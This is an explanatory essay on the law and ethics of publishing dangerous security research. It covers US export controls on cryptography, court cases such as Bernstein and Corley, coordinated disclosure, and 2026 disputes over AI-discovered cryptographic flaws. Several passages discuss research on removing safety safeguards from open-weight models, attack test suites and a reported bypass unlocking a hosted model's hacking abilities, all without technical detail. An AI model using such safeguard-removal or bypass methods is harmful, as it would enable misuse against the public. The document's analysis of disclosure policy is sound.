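Developers could still give a reviewer facts, such as whether a fix is possible and how long it would take, without making the decision. The Study Group's appeal committee is a partial model, because the NSA's director appointed only a minority of its members. A committee for AI papers would need members whom neither developers nor governments had chosen, and authors would need to know in advance what could justify a delay. Because review would be voluntary, the committee would still see only the work of researchers who were already willing to listen.

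## Export rules and the limits set by courts

Export rules bind everyone under US jurisdiction, including people who never apply for a patent or a grant, whereas voluntary review reached only authors who agreed to take part. Breaking export rules can be a crime. Most of these rules concern goods, but they became a problem for researchers because they also cover technical information, which people can export by telling it to a foreigner.

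### A conference talk as an export

Two sets of US export rules covered cryptography. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) covered military items on the Munitions List, and the Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) covered a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The two overlapped, but most encryption products above a modest strength were still on the Munitions List in 1996, according to the National Research Council. Both sets of rules also covered technical data about listed items. Officials used the rules on technical data to restrict academic work at open scientific meetings inside the United States, reasoning that foreigners who heard the data might take it abroad.

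Joseph Meyer relied on the ITAR when he wrote to the IEEE in July 1977. According to Corrigan-Gibbs, Meyer listed the journal issues containing Martin Hellman's articles, without naming Hellman, and warned that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect". If Meyer was right about the law, researchers might need a licence to publish a paper.

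Hellman consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who found nothing in the rules on classified information or atomic secrets that prevented publishing unclassified cryptography. The Arms Export Control Act, read broadly, could make a public talk about algorithms an export of arms, but it was unclear whether a prosecution would survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Schwartz concluded that Hellman could legally publish, but warned that if a court disagreed, Stanford could not pay Hellman's fine or go to jail for him.

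Schwartz advised against letting Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, present their own papers. The students were not Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would be harder on a new PhD than on a tenured professor. They wanted to speak anyway, but changed their minds after talking to their families. On 10 October they stood on stage at Cornell University while Hellman presented their work.

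Meyer had no enforcement authority. His letter changed who spoke but did not keep any of the results from the audience. Vague rules can affect researchers even when no one is prosecuted, because careful people avoid whatever the rules might cover.

### The Justice Department's objections

The President's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Justice Department whether the ITAR could lawfully restrict cryptographic ideas that private researchers had developed without government support. In May 1978 the department's lawyers answered that the rules, as written, were unconstitutional. The rules were a prior restraint because they required people to get official permission before speaking, and American courts presume that prior restraints are invalid. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*,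 the opinion also found that the licensing scheme lacked meaningful safeguards.

The Justice Department's *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1981) describes two changes that the department's lawyers had earlier thought might have made the licensing rules for cryptography constitutional. Officials would need precise standards for refusing a licence, and the government would have to go to court promptly whenever it barred somebody from communicating.

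By 1981 the State Department had drafted a narrower set of rules that still did not require the government to go to court. The Justice Department considered the draft an improvement but thought officials could still apply it unconstitutionally. In its view, the government's power to demand a licence depended largely on the speaker's relationship with the foreign recipient. The government could demand one from an American who had agreed to help a foreign company acquire or use military technology, and from someone who shared technical data to promote a sale. It generally could not demand one from a speaker who had no foreign connection and merely had reason to believe that a foreigner might take the information home and use it to make weapons. The Justice Department's *Revised Proposed International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR)* (1984) repeats two examples of such speakers, a university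 lecturer and an engineer who talks about theory with foreign friends at home. The Justice Department allowed an exception for special circumstances, such as a grave and immediate threat to national security.

They took this distinction partly from the case of Edler Industries, an aerospace firm that had agreed to give a French company technical help. The State Department refused a licence, Edler sent the information anyway, and a jury convicted the firm. In 1978 an appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had read the export rules too broadly. The court held that the rules covered only technical data directly and significantly related to items on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the government had to show that the exporter knew, or had reason to know, that the recipient intended the prohibited use. Within those limits, the court said, the government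 could require a licence because it was regulating the act of assisting a foreign company.

Someone who agreed to remove a model's safeguards for a foreign army would be in much the same position as Edler, because they would have joined in the army's project. A researcher who posted the same method online would not have joined in it and would be closer to the lecturer, even if the army read the post and the harm was identical.

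In a 1984 memorandum, Justice Department lawyers wrote about information already in the public domain: "we cannot conceive of circumstances in which its export could ...". The government still required licences to export cryptography through the 1990s. Researchers could cite the department's opinions, but courts were not bound by them.

A court did approve one prior restraint on technical information during this period. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although its author had used public sources. The National Research Council explains that under the Atomic Energy Act, such information is secret from the moment it is created, even if a private person creates it. The injunction ended after a newspaper published similar information. A judge may therefore approve a prior restraint if the danger seems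 great enough, but the order is useless once someone else publishes the same information.

### The same code in a book and on a disk

For much of the 1990s, exporters could easily get permission only for weak encryption, typically with keys of up to 40 bits. A 40-bit key has $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. The DES cipher's 56-bit key has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ times as many. In January 1997, Ian Goldberg, a Berkeley graduate student, used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

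Philip Zimmermann's program for encrypting email, Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), used 128-bit keys. He released it for free in 1991, others put it on the internet, and copies soon reached users abroad. Federal investigators spent about three years examining whether he had illegally exported a munition. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether putting a program online was an export.

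Export rules treated printed books very differently from software, and PGP's supporters took advantage of this. In 1995 MIT Press published a book containing the program's source code, the text that programmers write and read. Two years later Zimmermann's company printed the code of a newer version, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages, corrected the errors and rebuilt the program. Users abroad had legally obtained software that the rules were meant to keep from them.

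Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department whether export rules covered Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, which includes the printed source code of several encryption programs. On 2 March 1994 the department told him that the book was in the public domain and outside its control. A week later he asked about a disk containing only the same source code. The department classified the disk as a munition, and Karn sued.

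The government had some reason to treat the disk differently from the book. In its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities*, filed later in the case, it stressed that Karn wanted to distribute working encryption software around the world. Someone with the disk could use the programs almost at once, whereas someone with the book had to type or scan the code and fix the mistakes. There is a similar difference between a paper that describes how to remove a model's safeguards and a tool that removes them. But the NSA was mainly worried about foreign governments, and the extra work would not have been much of an obstacle for them because they could hire people to type in the code.

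Daniel Bernstein had a similar dispute over Snuffle, a cipher he wrote as a graduate student at Berkeley. According to the court's account in *Bernstein v. U.S.*, the State Department recognised that Snuffle was a bare algorithm and not part of a finished program, but still required a licence to export it. Bernstein argued that he was not free to teach, publish or discuss his work. Officials had at first seemed to restrict his explanatory paper too, and it was only after he sued in 1995 that they said they had not meant to.

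Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook containing the code, but would need a licence to export the programs in electronic form.

The three cases had different outcomes:

| Case | Rulings | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Karn | A district court in Washington upheld the control on the disk in March 1996, because it concerned what the disk could do and not the ideas on it. | An appeals court sent the case back in January 1997 because the rules had changed. It ended without a further ruling on free speech. |
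| Bernstein | A district court in California found the licensing rules unconstitutional in 1996, and their replacements in 1997. An appeals court agreed in May 1999. | The appeals court withdrew its opinion in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rules changed again before it did, and the district court dismissed the case in 2003. |
| Junger | A district court in Ohio upheld the rules in July 1998, finding that encryption code is mainly functional. | An appeals court reversed this in April 2000 and held that source code is protected speech. It sent the case back without deciding whether the new rules were lawful. |

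Bernstein's victories are the best known of these rulings. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of State* (1996), Judge Marilyn Hall Patel of the U.S. District Court held that the ITAR's licensing of encryption software was an unlawful prior restraint. After the government moved the rules to the Commerce Department, the District Court held that the new version was also an unlawful prior restraint. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on the case, Patel noted that the restraint covered scholars' most common activities, including teaching a class and speaking at a conference, whenever they involved cryptographic source code. She also saw little reason to treat electronic and printed text differently.

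The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. The vote was two to one, according to Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds that the Export Administration Regulations* (2003). The majority stressed that its decision was narrow and did not mean that all software is speech. The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a way to control a computer, a view close to the one that had prevailed in Karn's case.

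The court withdrew the 1999 opinion within five months, so it is not binding precedent, though people sometimes cite it as if it had settled that code is speech and that the government cannot license it. The ruling in Junger's appeal still stands, which makes it the better authority on whether code is speech, but it gives researchers less protection. The appeals court accepted that the government may regulate code for what it does, as long as the regulation serves a substantial interest and meets the other requirements of intermediate scrutiny. The government can meet this standard much more easily than the one for prior restraints.

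Bernstein continued his lawsuit after the appeals court sent it back. In his *Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* of April 2002, he argued that speech counts as aiding a crime only if the speaker specifically intends to help, and that the export rules required no such intent. The court dismissed the case without deciding this question, after government lawyers said they would not enforce the disputed rules against the kind of research he described.

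### The relaxations of 1996 and 2000

President Clinton moved most civilian encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover users' keys. Clinton's order stated that the government controlled encryption software because of what it could do, not because of any information it contained. This reasoning anticipated the free-speech argument in Bernstein's case.

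The government gave up most of the remaining restrictions over the next four years. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, in September 1999 it announced that companies could export encryption of any key length to most users after a technical review, except in countries it considered sponsors of terrorism. New regulations followed in January 2000, and another set in October simplified exports to 23 countries. The most important change for researchers was that anyone could post encryption source code publicly without a licence if they told the government where it was. Since 2021, they have had to notify the government only if the cryptography is non-standard.

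No final court ruling forced the government to loosen its export rules on encryption, and the courts had disagreed with each other. Software companies had complained for years that foreign competitors could sell strong encryption while they could not. The National Research Council notes that Congress had already recommended in 1969 that officials consider foreign availability when licensing exports. This is an early legal form of the marginal-risk argument, which holds that there is little benefit in stopping an American from selling something that foreigners can buy elsewhere. The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, particularly over the treatment of source code.

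### A ban on distributing a working tool

The government had more success in court with rules that did not require permission in advance. A 1998 US copyright law bans distributing tools designed mainly to defeat the technical protections on copyrighted works. In November 1999 Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, posted a program called DeCSS on its website. The program removed the encryption that kept people from copying films on DVD. Eight film studios sued, and a judge ordered Corley to take the program down and stop knowingly linking to other sites that offered it.

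In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), the appeals court in New York accepted that computer code is speech but upheld the order. It reasoned that a program both conveys information to programmers and makes a computer do something. Because the ban concerned what the program did, regardless of the ideas the code expressed, the court used intermediate scrutiny. The court did not think the order was pointless, even though hundreds of other sites had offered copies of DeCSS.

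DeCSS is closer to a ready-made tool for removing safeguards than Bernstein's and Junger's encryption programs are, because it defeated a protection that somebody else had put in place, while theirs protected information. Corley's role was also similar to that of a site hosting such tools, since he had not written the program.

The copyright law probably does not apply to AI safeguards, because refusal training is meant to stop dangerous answers, not to control access to a copyrighted work. But Congress could pass a similar ban on tools designed mainly to remove safeguards, and it would have to decide how to treat research. The copyright law exempts some good-faith encryption research, although the trial judge found that Corley was not doing any. Drafters of an AI law would face a harder problem with test suites like TamperBench, which contains working attacks so that developers can test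 their defences. Banning such suites would keep developers from finding out that a safeguard fails.

### A paper that a court delayed for two years

English courts can stop a publication more easily than American courts can. In 2012, Flavio Garcia of the University of Birmingham, with Roel Verdult and Barış Ege of Radboud University in the Netherlands, found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a cipher used in car keys. A chip in the key has to reply correctly to a coded challenge before the engine will start. Volkswagen and several other manufacturers used the system in millions of cars.

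The researchers told the chip's manufacturer and planned to present a paper in August 2013, but in June Volkswagen obtained an injunction from the High Court in London. The cipher was secret, and the researchers had worked it out from software that came with a locksmith's device sold online. The judge thought the software's makers had probably obtained the cipher improperly, and that the researchers should have realised this. He recognised the value of academic freedom, but gave more weight to the risk that criminals would use the paper to steal cars. Volkswagen had proposed a version without the cipher, but the researchers had refused because they considered the cipher essential to the paper.

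The paper appeared in August 2015, after the two sides agreed to remove a single sentence. The injunction is hard to defend in hindsight, because if removing one sentence was enough, the parties could have done it in 2013. The delay might have helped if manufacturers had replaced the chips in cars already on the road, but they had no easy way to do that. Thieves could also have bought the locksmith's device, as the researchers had.

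Volkswagen's argument depended on a trade secret. A researcher who studies an open-weight model does not need one, because the developer has published the weights. The developer of a hosted model would have a better chance with this argument if someone used leaked internal documents to get past its safeguards. If the researcher had only sent prompts to the model, there might be no secret for the court to protect, though the researcher might have broken the developer's terms of use. In the United States, the developer would also have to overcome the presumption against prior restraint.

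### How current export rules treat papers, code and weights

The EAR now exclude published information and software, meaning anything made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. Posting it on an open website is enough. They also exclude the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, and authors can send a manuscript to foreign co-authors or conference organisers before it appears. A preprint on safeguard removal therefore needs no export licence, and neither does code released with it or an edited model that anyone can download.

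This freedom has limits. Someone who privately gives a removal method to a foreign military intelligence service can break other parts of the rules, much as Edler did. The exclusion also doesn't cover material that researchers share only with selected people. Such material usually needs no licence, because removal methods are not on the Commerce Department's list, but the department has authority over it and can impose a requirement later. A researcher who gives an edited model only to vetted colleagues, some of them abroad, is therefore more exposed to export rules than one who gives it to everybody. George Davida was in a similar position when he sought a patent instead of publishing.

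In January 2025 the Commerce Department briefly came closer to regulating models directly. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer had not published them, if training had taken more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The department used computing as a proxy for a model's capability and exempted open-weight models, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even above the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, the Bureau of Industry and Security also told companies that rented out computing to ask certain foreign customers whether they intended to export a covered model after training it.

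The exemption for weaker closed models makes sense on the marginal-risk argument, since an adversary could download something better. The exemption for open weights is harder to justify on safety grounds, because the most capable model in the world would have fallen outside the rule if its developer had published the weights. That exemption was, however, consistent with the principle that the government does not license published information.

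A threshold based on computing could not have identified edited models anyway. Anthropic's team needed about 2,200 hours of processor time to remove GLM-5.3's restrictions. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly what a modern data-centre chip can do, that comes to

$$2{,}200 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \approx 8 \times 10^{21}$$

operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold. Encryption rules could use key length as a rough measure of how much trouble a product would cause the NSA. Nobody has a comparable number for how much a removal method helps an attacker.

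The rule on weights never really operated, because the Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Diffusion Rule and did not enforce it in the meantime. It formally repealed the rule only in late 2026 (Gayed, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, 2026). A new rule took effect on 19 November. The Bureau of Industry and Security says this rule is meant to close a gap that let foreigners use restricted chips remotely, through data centres in other countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Data centres now need a licence for advanced chips if they provide significant computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This could make it harder for such companies to train or run large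 models, but it doesn't restrict papers about those models.

The department has had trouble writing rules that cover attack tools without obstructing research. In 2015 it proposed controls on technology for developing "intrusion software", roughly, programs that defeat a computer's protections. Security researchers objected that they might need a licence to report a flaw to a foreign software maker. The version that took effect in 2022 exempts vulnerability disclosure.

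### The order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department responded to a reported safeguard bypass by using export rules against the model rather than against the people who had found the bypass. On 12 June it told Anthropic that no foreigner anywhere, including Anthropic's own employees in the United States, could have access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 without a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that an American company had warned senior officials about a way past the safeguards that gave users access to the model's unrestricted hacking abilities. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

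Anthropic thought the directive was a serious overreaction. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says the reported technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had seen a demonstration that found a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which it said other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic had an interest in making the problem look small, but the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so outsiders could do little to check either side's account.

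In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described a broader danger, that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters (2026), which saw a copy. The head of the department's export-control bureau later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

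Mayer Brown found several parts of the order legally doubtful. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated use of the model over the internet as an export, although it had published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not one. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) points out that the department often sends chip companies private letters of this kind, but about particular customers; an order covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

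An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers could use Fable 5 again on 1 July. Now that the order has been withdrawn, a court is unlikely to decide whether it was legal. The encryption cases ended similarly, because the government changed its rules before an appeals court made a final ruling.

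The order could achieve what the department wanted because Anthropic hosts both models and could switch them off. No order could have withdrawn GLM-5.3 once people had downloaded it. But this use of export rules may discourage research. If one report of a bypass can take a product away from hundreds of millions of people, a developer has a reason to avoid working with outside testers, and its competitors have a reason to exaggerate what they find.

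### What courts would probably allow

Current export rules do not restrict published research, but Congress or the Commerce Department could change them. A court would probably strike down a requirement to get a licence before publishing a paper on safeguard removal. The government's lawyers took that view of similar rules for cryptography. Every judge who has upheld controls on code did so because of what code can do when a computer runs it, and that reason does not apply to a paper written for people to read.

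The government might argue, as it did against *The Progressive*, that a particular paper was so dangerous that a court should block its publication before a trial. It would then have to show that the paper, rather than the model's release, created the danger, which would be very difficult if edited versions of the model were already online. The argument that a paper adds little marginal risk could therefore be a good defence for an individual researcher in court, even though it is a weak guide for the whole field.

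The law on code is less certain. The government would have a reasonable chance of defending a law like the one in Corley's case if that law banned the distribution of working removal tools, left papers alone and exempted genuine research. A rule that made programmers apply for a licence before sharing code would be much riskier for the government, although no binding appellate ruling forbids it.

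An edited model probably has the weakest claim to protection. The courts in Bernstein's and Junger's cases treated source code as protected speech partly because programmers read it and use it to exchange ideas. A model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody reads that way. But researchers do study them, and Young published edited models partly so that others could repeat measurements on the same weights. A court might accept that this use is expressive and still uphold a ban on offering the models to the general public.

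Since 2020, an exception in the EAR has let the Commerce Department control computer files for making guns, even after someone posts them online, if the files are ready to load into a 3D printer or similar machine. The department could add a similar exception for edited models that are ready to run. American sites would then need a licence before letting foreigners download them.

Such a rule would miss much of the problem because it would control only what leaves the country. A site could still offer edited models to Americans, some of whom would misuse them. Sites abroad could offer them to everyone, and many of the original models come from China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, but the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic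 unite against open models*. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research".

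## Private notice and delayed publication

Researchers who find a flaw in someone else's software often delay publication even when no court order or licensing rule requires it. In this practice, called coordinated disclosure, they first tell the people who can fix the flaw, then publish after an agreed time. Once the flaw is fixed, publication is much less risky. The NSA's voluntary review in the 1980s also took place before publication, but the agency could only ask authors to change or withhold their papers.

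### How software security does it

Organisations differ in the details, but a typical case goes through four steps:

1. The researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, meaning the company or volunteers who maintain the software, with enough detail to reproduce it.
2. The two sides settle on a period, often 90 days, during which the researcher stays quiet.
3. The vendor writes a fix and sends it to users.
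4. The researcher publishes, sometimes a few weeks after the fix so that users have time to install it.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, did much to establish the 90-day period. The team shortens the period to seven days if attackers are already exploiting the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports between researchers and vendors, normally allows 45 days.

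If the vendor does nothing, the researcher publishes anyway when the deadline passes. This exposes users to attack, but vendors would have little reason to hurry if researchers never enforced the deadline, because vendors pay for the repair while users suffer most of the harm if it never comes. By Project Zero's own count in 2019, vendors had met the deadline for about 96% of the flaws it reported.

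Strict deadlines can also produce silly results. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the fix, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Project Zero soon added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors that were about to release a fix.

Giving notice can also be risky for the researcher. When Flavio Garcia and his colleagues gave notice of the car-key weaknesses, Volkswagen had time to obtain its injunction. A deadline pressures a vendor only if the researcher is free to publish when it passes.

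### Notice to the developers of hosted models

Researchers who study hosted models have adopted parts of this procedure, but they disagree on whom to tell. Among teams with 2026 papers, one gave OpenAI full details before publishing, another notified three developers, and a third notified nobody because it judged that its paper contained nothing new.

Full details are more useful to a developer than a general warning because its staff can use them to reproduce the failure and check whether a fix works. Notifying several developers makes sense when the same technique works on several models, because any developer left out would learn of the flaw at the same time as attackers. But each additional recipient could leak the details.

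The decision to notify nobody rests on the marginal-risk argument, applied here to defenders. A private report adds little if the developer already knows about the technique. But researchers have to guess what the developer knows. A developer may have read about a technique years ago and wrongly believe that its current model resists it. Sending an email is a much smaller burden than withholding a paper or its code, so even modest doubt about what the developer knows is enough to justify giving notice.

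A statement that researchers notified a developer is also weak evidence that the notice helped anyone. Readers would need to know whether the developer changed anything and whether the researchers then retested their technique.

The developer of a hosted model could add a filter within days, because users don't have to install anything. But a filter that blocks one way of getting past a safeguard may miss a reworded version, whereas correcting faulty code in ordinary software can often remove the flaw completely. Retraining the model could take much longer than adding a filter and still leave gaps. Ninety days may therefore be unnecessarily long for a narrow fix and too short for a general one. Agreeing on a period for each case would be more sensible, with a fixed maximum so that a developer can't delay publication indefinitely.

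Who receives the notice also matters, because officials can restrict a model but only its developer can repair the safeguards. The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models reportedly came after a company warned senior officials about a safeguard bypass.

### HAWK and the lattice papers

In 2026 AI companies also had to decide what to do with flaws that their own models had found in cryptography. They handled three such findings very differently, largely because the flawed schemes ranged from one that nobody relied on to one that most internet users did.

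Anthropic published an attack on HAWK on 28 July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). HAWK was a scheme for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. It was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength.

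Halving the strength reduces an attacker's work by much more than half, because each additional bit of strength doubles the work. Breaking a scheme with 128 bits of strength takes about $2^{128}$ steps. If an attack reduces the strength to 64 bits, it takes

$$2^{64} \approx 1.8 \times 10^{19}$$

steps, which is also the factor by which the work has fallen.

HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after publication, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed the scheme, so there were no users to protect while engineers prepared a replacement. A long delay would have achieved little, and reviewers would have spent more time on a flawed candidate.

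Anthropic's next major findings concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. It is a leading form of post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. Two US standards use it, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, so a serious attack would have undermined the systems that organisations were being urged to adopt.

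Anthropic shared these results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, on 16 November, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). CIRG published its assessment two weeks later, on 30 November, the day Anthropic released the papers.

The most prominent result was an attack for quantum computers on structured lattices, whose regular patterns make the cryptography more efficient. Two numbers describe the size of the problem: $n$, the size of each structured component, and $k$, the number of components. If $k$ stays fixed, the attack takes about

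$$n^{O(\log n)}$$

steps. As $n$ grows, this increases much more slowly than experts had expected. But the standards keep $n$ at 256 and reach higher security levels by increasing $k$, so the improvement doesn't translate into a practical attack on them. CIRG estimated that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would fall far short of what the attack needs against the smallest versions of the two standards. Older attacks need vastly less computing and are still far out of reach.

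The two-week delay gave independent experts time to assess how serious the results were, so that their assessment could appear alongside the papers. Nobody repaired anything in that time, but the assessment was valuable because readers could easily have mistaken a mathematical advance for a broken standard. The panel also said that other results in the papers strengthened the foundations of unstructured lattices, which some alternative systems use. Anthropic's findings therefore pointed out a weakness and helped defenders choose between systems.

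During the wait, on 26 November, *Nature* ran a story that speculated about a devastating breakthrough (Knodel, 2026, *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*). A social media post then drew attention to CIRG's new website, which listed well-known cryptographers and promised a statement. Knodel finds it ironic that people took the creation of a group for giving measured advice as a sign of catastrophe. There were even rumours that AI had nearly settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*).

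Knodel thinks everyone should have waited for the disclosure. That is reasonable advice, but a disclosure plan is unlikely to work if it relies on journalists and investors being patient. Two weeks was short enough that the panel could soon replace the rumours with an assessment.

CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon, and publication makes this easier for everyone, including attackers. The risk seems acceptable because the attack is still far from a practical break. The panel advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, choose the highest security level they can support, and design systems so that a failed scheme can be replaced quickly. It also asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how hard they had tried. Defenders learn from failed attacks which systems they can trust, and they lose this information when a company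 keeps all its cryptography research secret.

### Weaknesses in cryptography now in use

The most serious of the three cases began in private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that at least three companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google, told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had been in talks with the administration since the summer. VandeHei writes that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it.

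On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, and eight technology companies backed the call. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that the warning referred to their discoveries (Anthropic, 2026). They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, do not affect the US post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

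Some confirmation comes from outside the companies and the US government. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid but not an immediate threat. Independent cryptographers had not published an assessment comparable to CIRG's, and could hardly do so without being told which algorithm was affected.

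Anthropic and OpenAI followed the first step of coordinated disclosure by reporting privately, but the rest of the procedure fits this case badly because no vendor maintains the mathematics. Standards bodies can recommend a replacement and browser makers can require one, but a very large number of organisations have to change their own systems. The companies also announced no publication date, so their arrangement is open-ended, like the secrecy order that George Davida received in 1978, although they reported their findings voluntarily.

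The repair is under way. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their move to post-quantum cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The internet company Cloudflare has moved its target for a complete switch from 2029 to 2027. Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting certain certificate authority keys based on P-256, a widely used elliptic curve, on 15 March 2027, according to *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won’t say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026). Certificate authorities vouch for the identity of websites. Elliptic-curve cryptography does much the same work as RSA but relies on a different mathematical problem.

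### What people inferred from partial disclosure

The public warnings were hard to interpret. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that on 2 December the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat" in its own statement, but said jointly with two other federal bodies the same day that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements can be true if the danger is serious but still some time away. But investors weren't reassured, and by Saturday afternoon bitcoin's price was more than 25% below its level before the warnings.

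Officials and companies had not explained whether the discoveries broke any algorithm completely or only weakened the assumptions behind it. Without that information, speculation grew increasingly dire, including fears that banks and large parts of the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, unintentionally added to the uncertainty when he wrote that his company had been briefed, that the matter was a "big deal" and that he couldn't yet give all the details, according to Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk.

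Experts soon began to narrow this down. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their attempts. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected cryptography library, inferred from the algorithms singled out in the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be a way for ordinary computers to attack 256-bit elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, but cautioned that cryptographers use "broken" more loosely than the public does. Neither account is confirmed. If they are right, a capable attacker would know where to start looking for the flaw, even though the companies have kept their method secret.

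Something similar happened in 2008, after the security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Vendors released fixes together on 8 July, and Kaminsky asked other experts to avoid public speculation for about a month. Thirteen days later, one expert guessed the flaw in public and a security firm posted details by accident. By then users could at least install a fix, whereas in the 2026 case most organisations had barely begun to replace their cryptography when the guessing started.

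The government probably couldn't have avoided giving hints. Organisations won't make an expensive upgrade without a reason, and advice that is specific enough to follow also shows which algorithms officials are worried about. An announcement therefore weakens the secrecy that the delay depends on, so it is best to make one only when people can start the repair.

### The criticism and the companies' reply

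The Rupture Brief, an online publication, complains that only two AI companies and the officials they consult know where the weaknesses are, and calls this knowledge their "private holding". This is a slight exaggeration, because Google was also involved in the talks, and Cloudflare and British officials received briefings. But everyone in this larger group either found the weaknesses or learned about them in confidence, so the public still depends on people who can't openly explain the problem.

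Soghoian, an independent security expert, understands that outsiders who know the details are sworn to secrecy and would risk losing access to further information if they spoke. He wants cryptographers to be briefed and allowed to talk, and he wants NIST, which sets civilian standards, rather than the NSA to speak for the government. NIST's statement of 3 December did not name any algorithms and did not seem to address the undisclosed findings.

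Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, but outsiders can't tell. A software vendor normally wants a reported flaw fixed. The NSA also breaks codes, so it could use a report about a weak algorithm for that purpose as well as for protection. Its public call for a faster switch suggests that it put protection first here.

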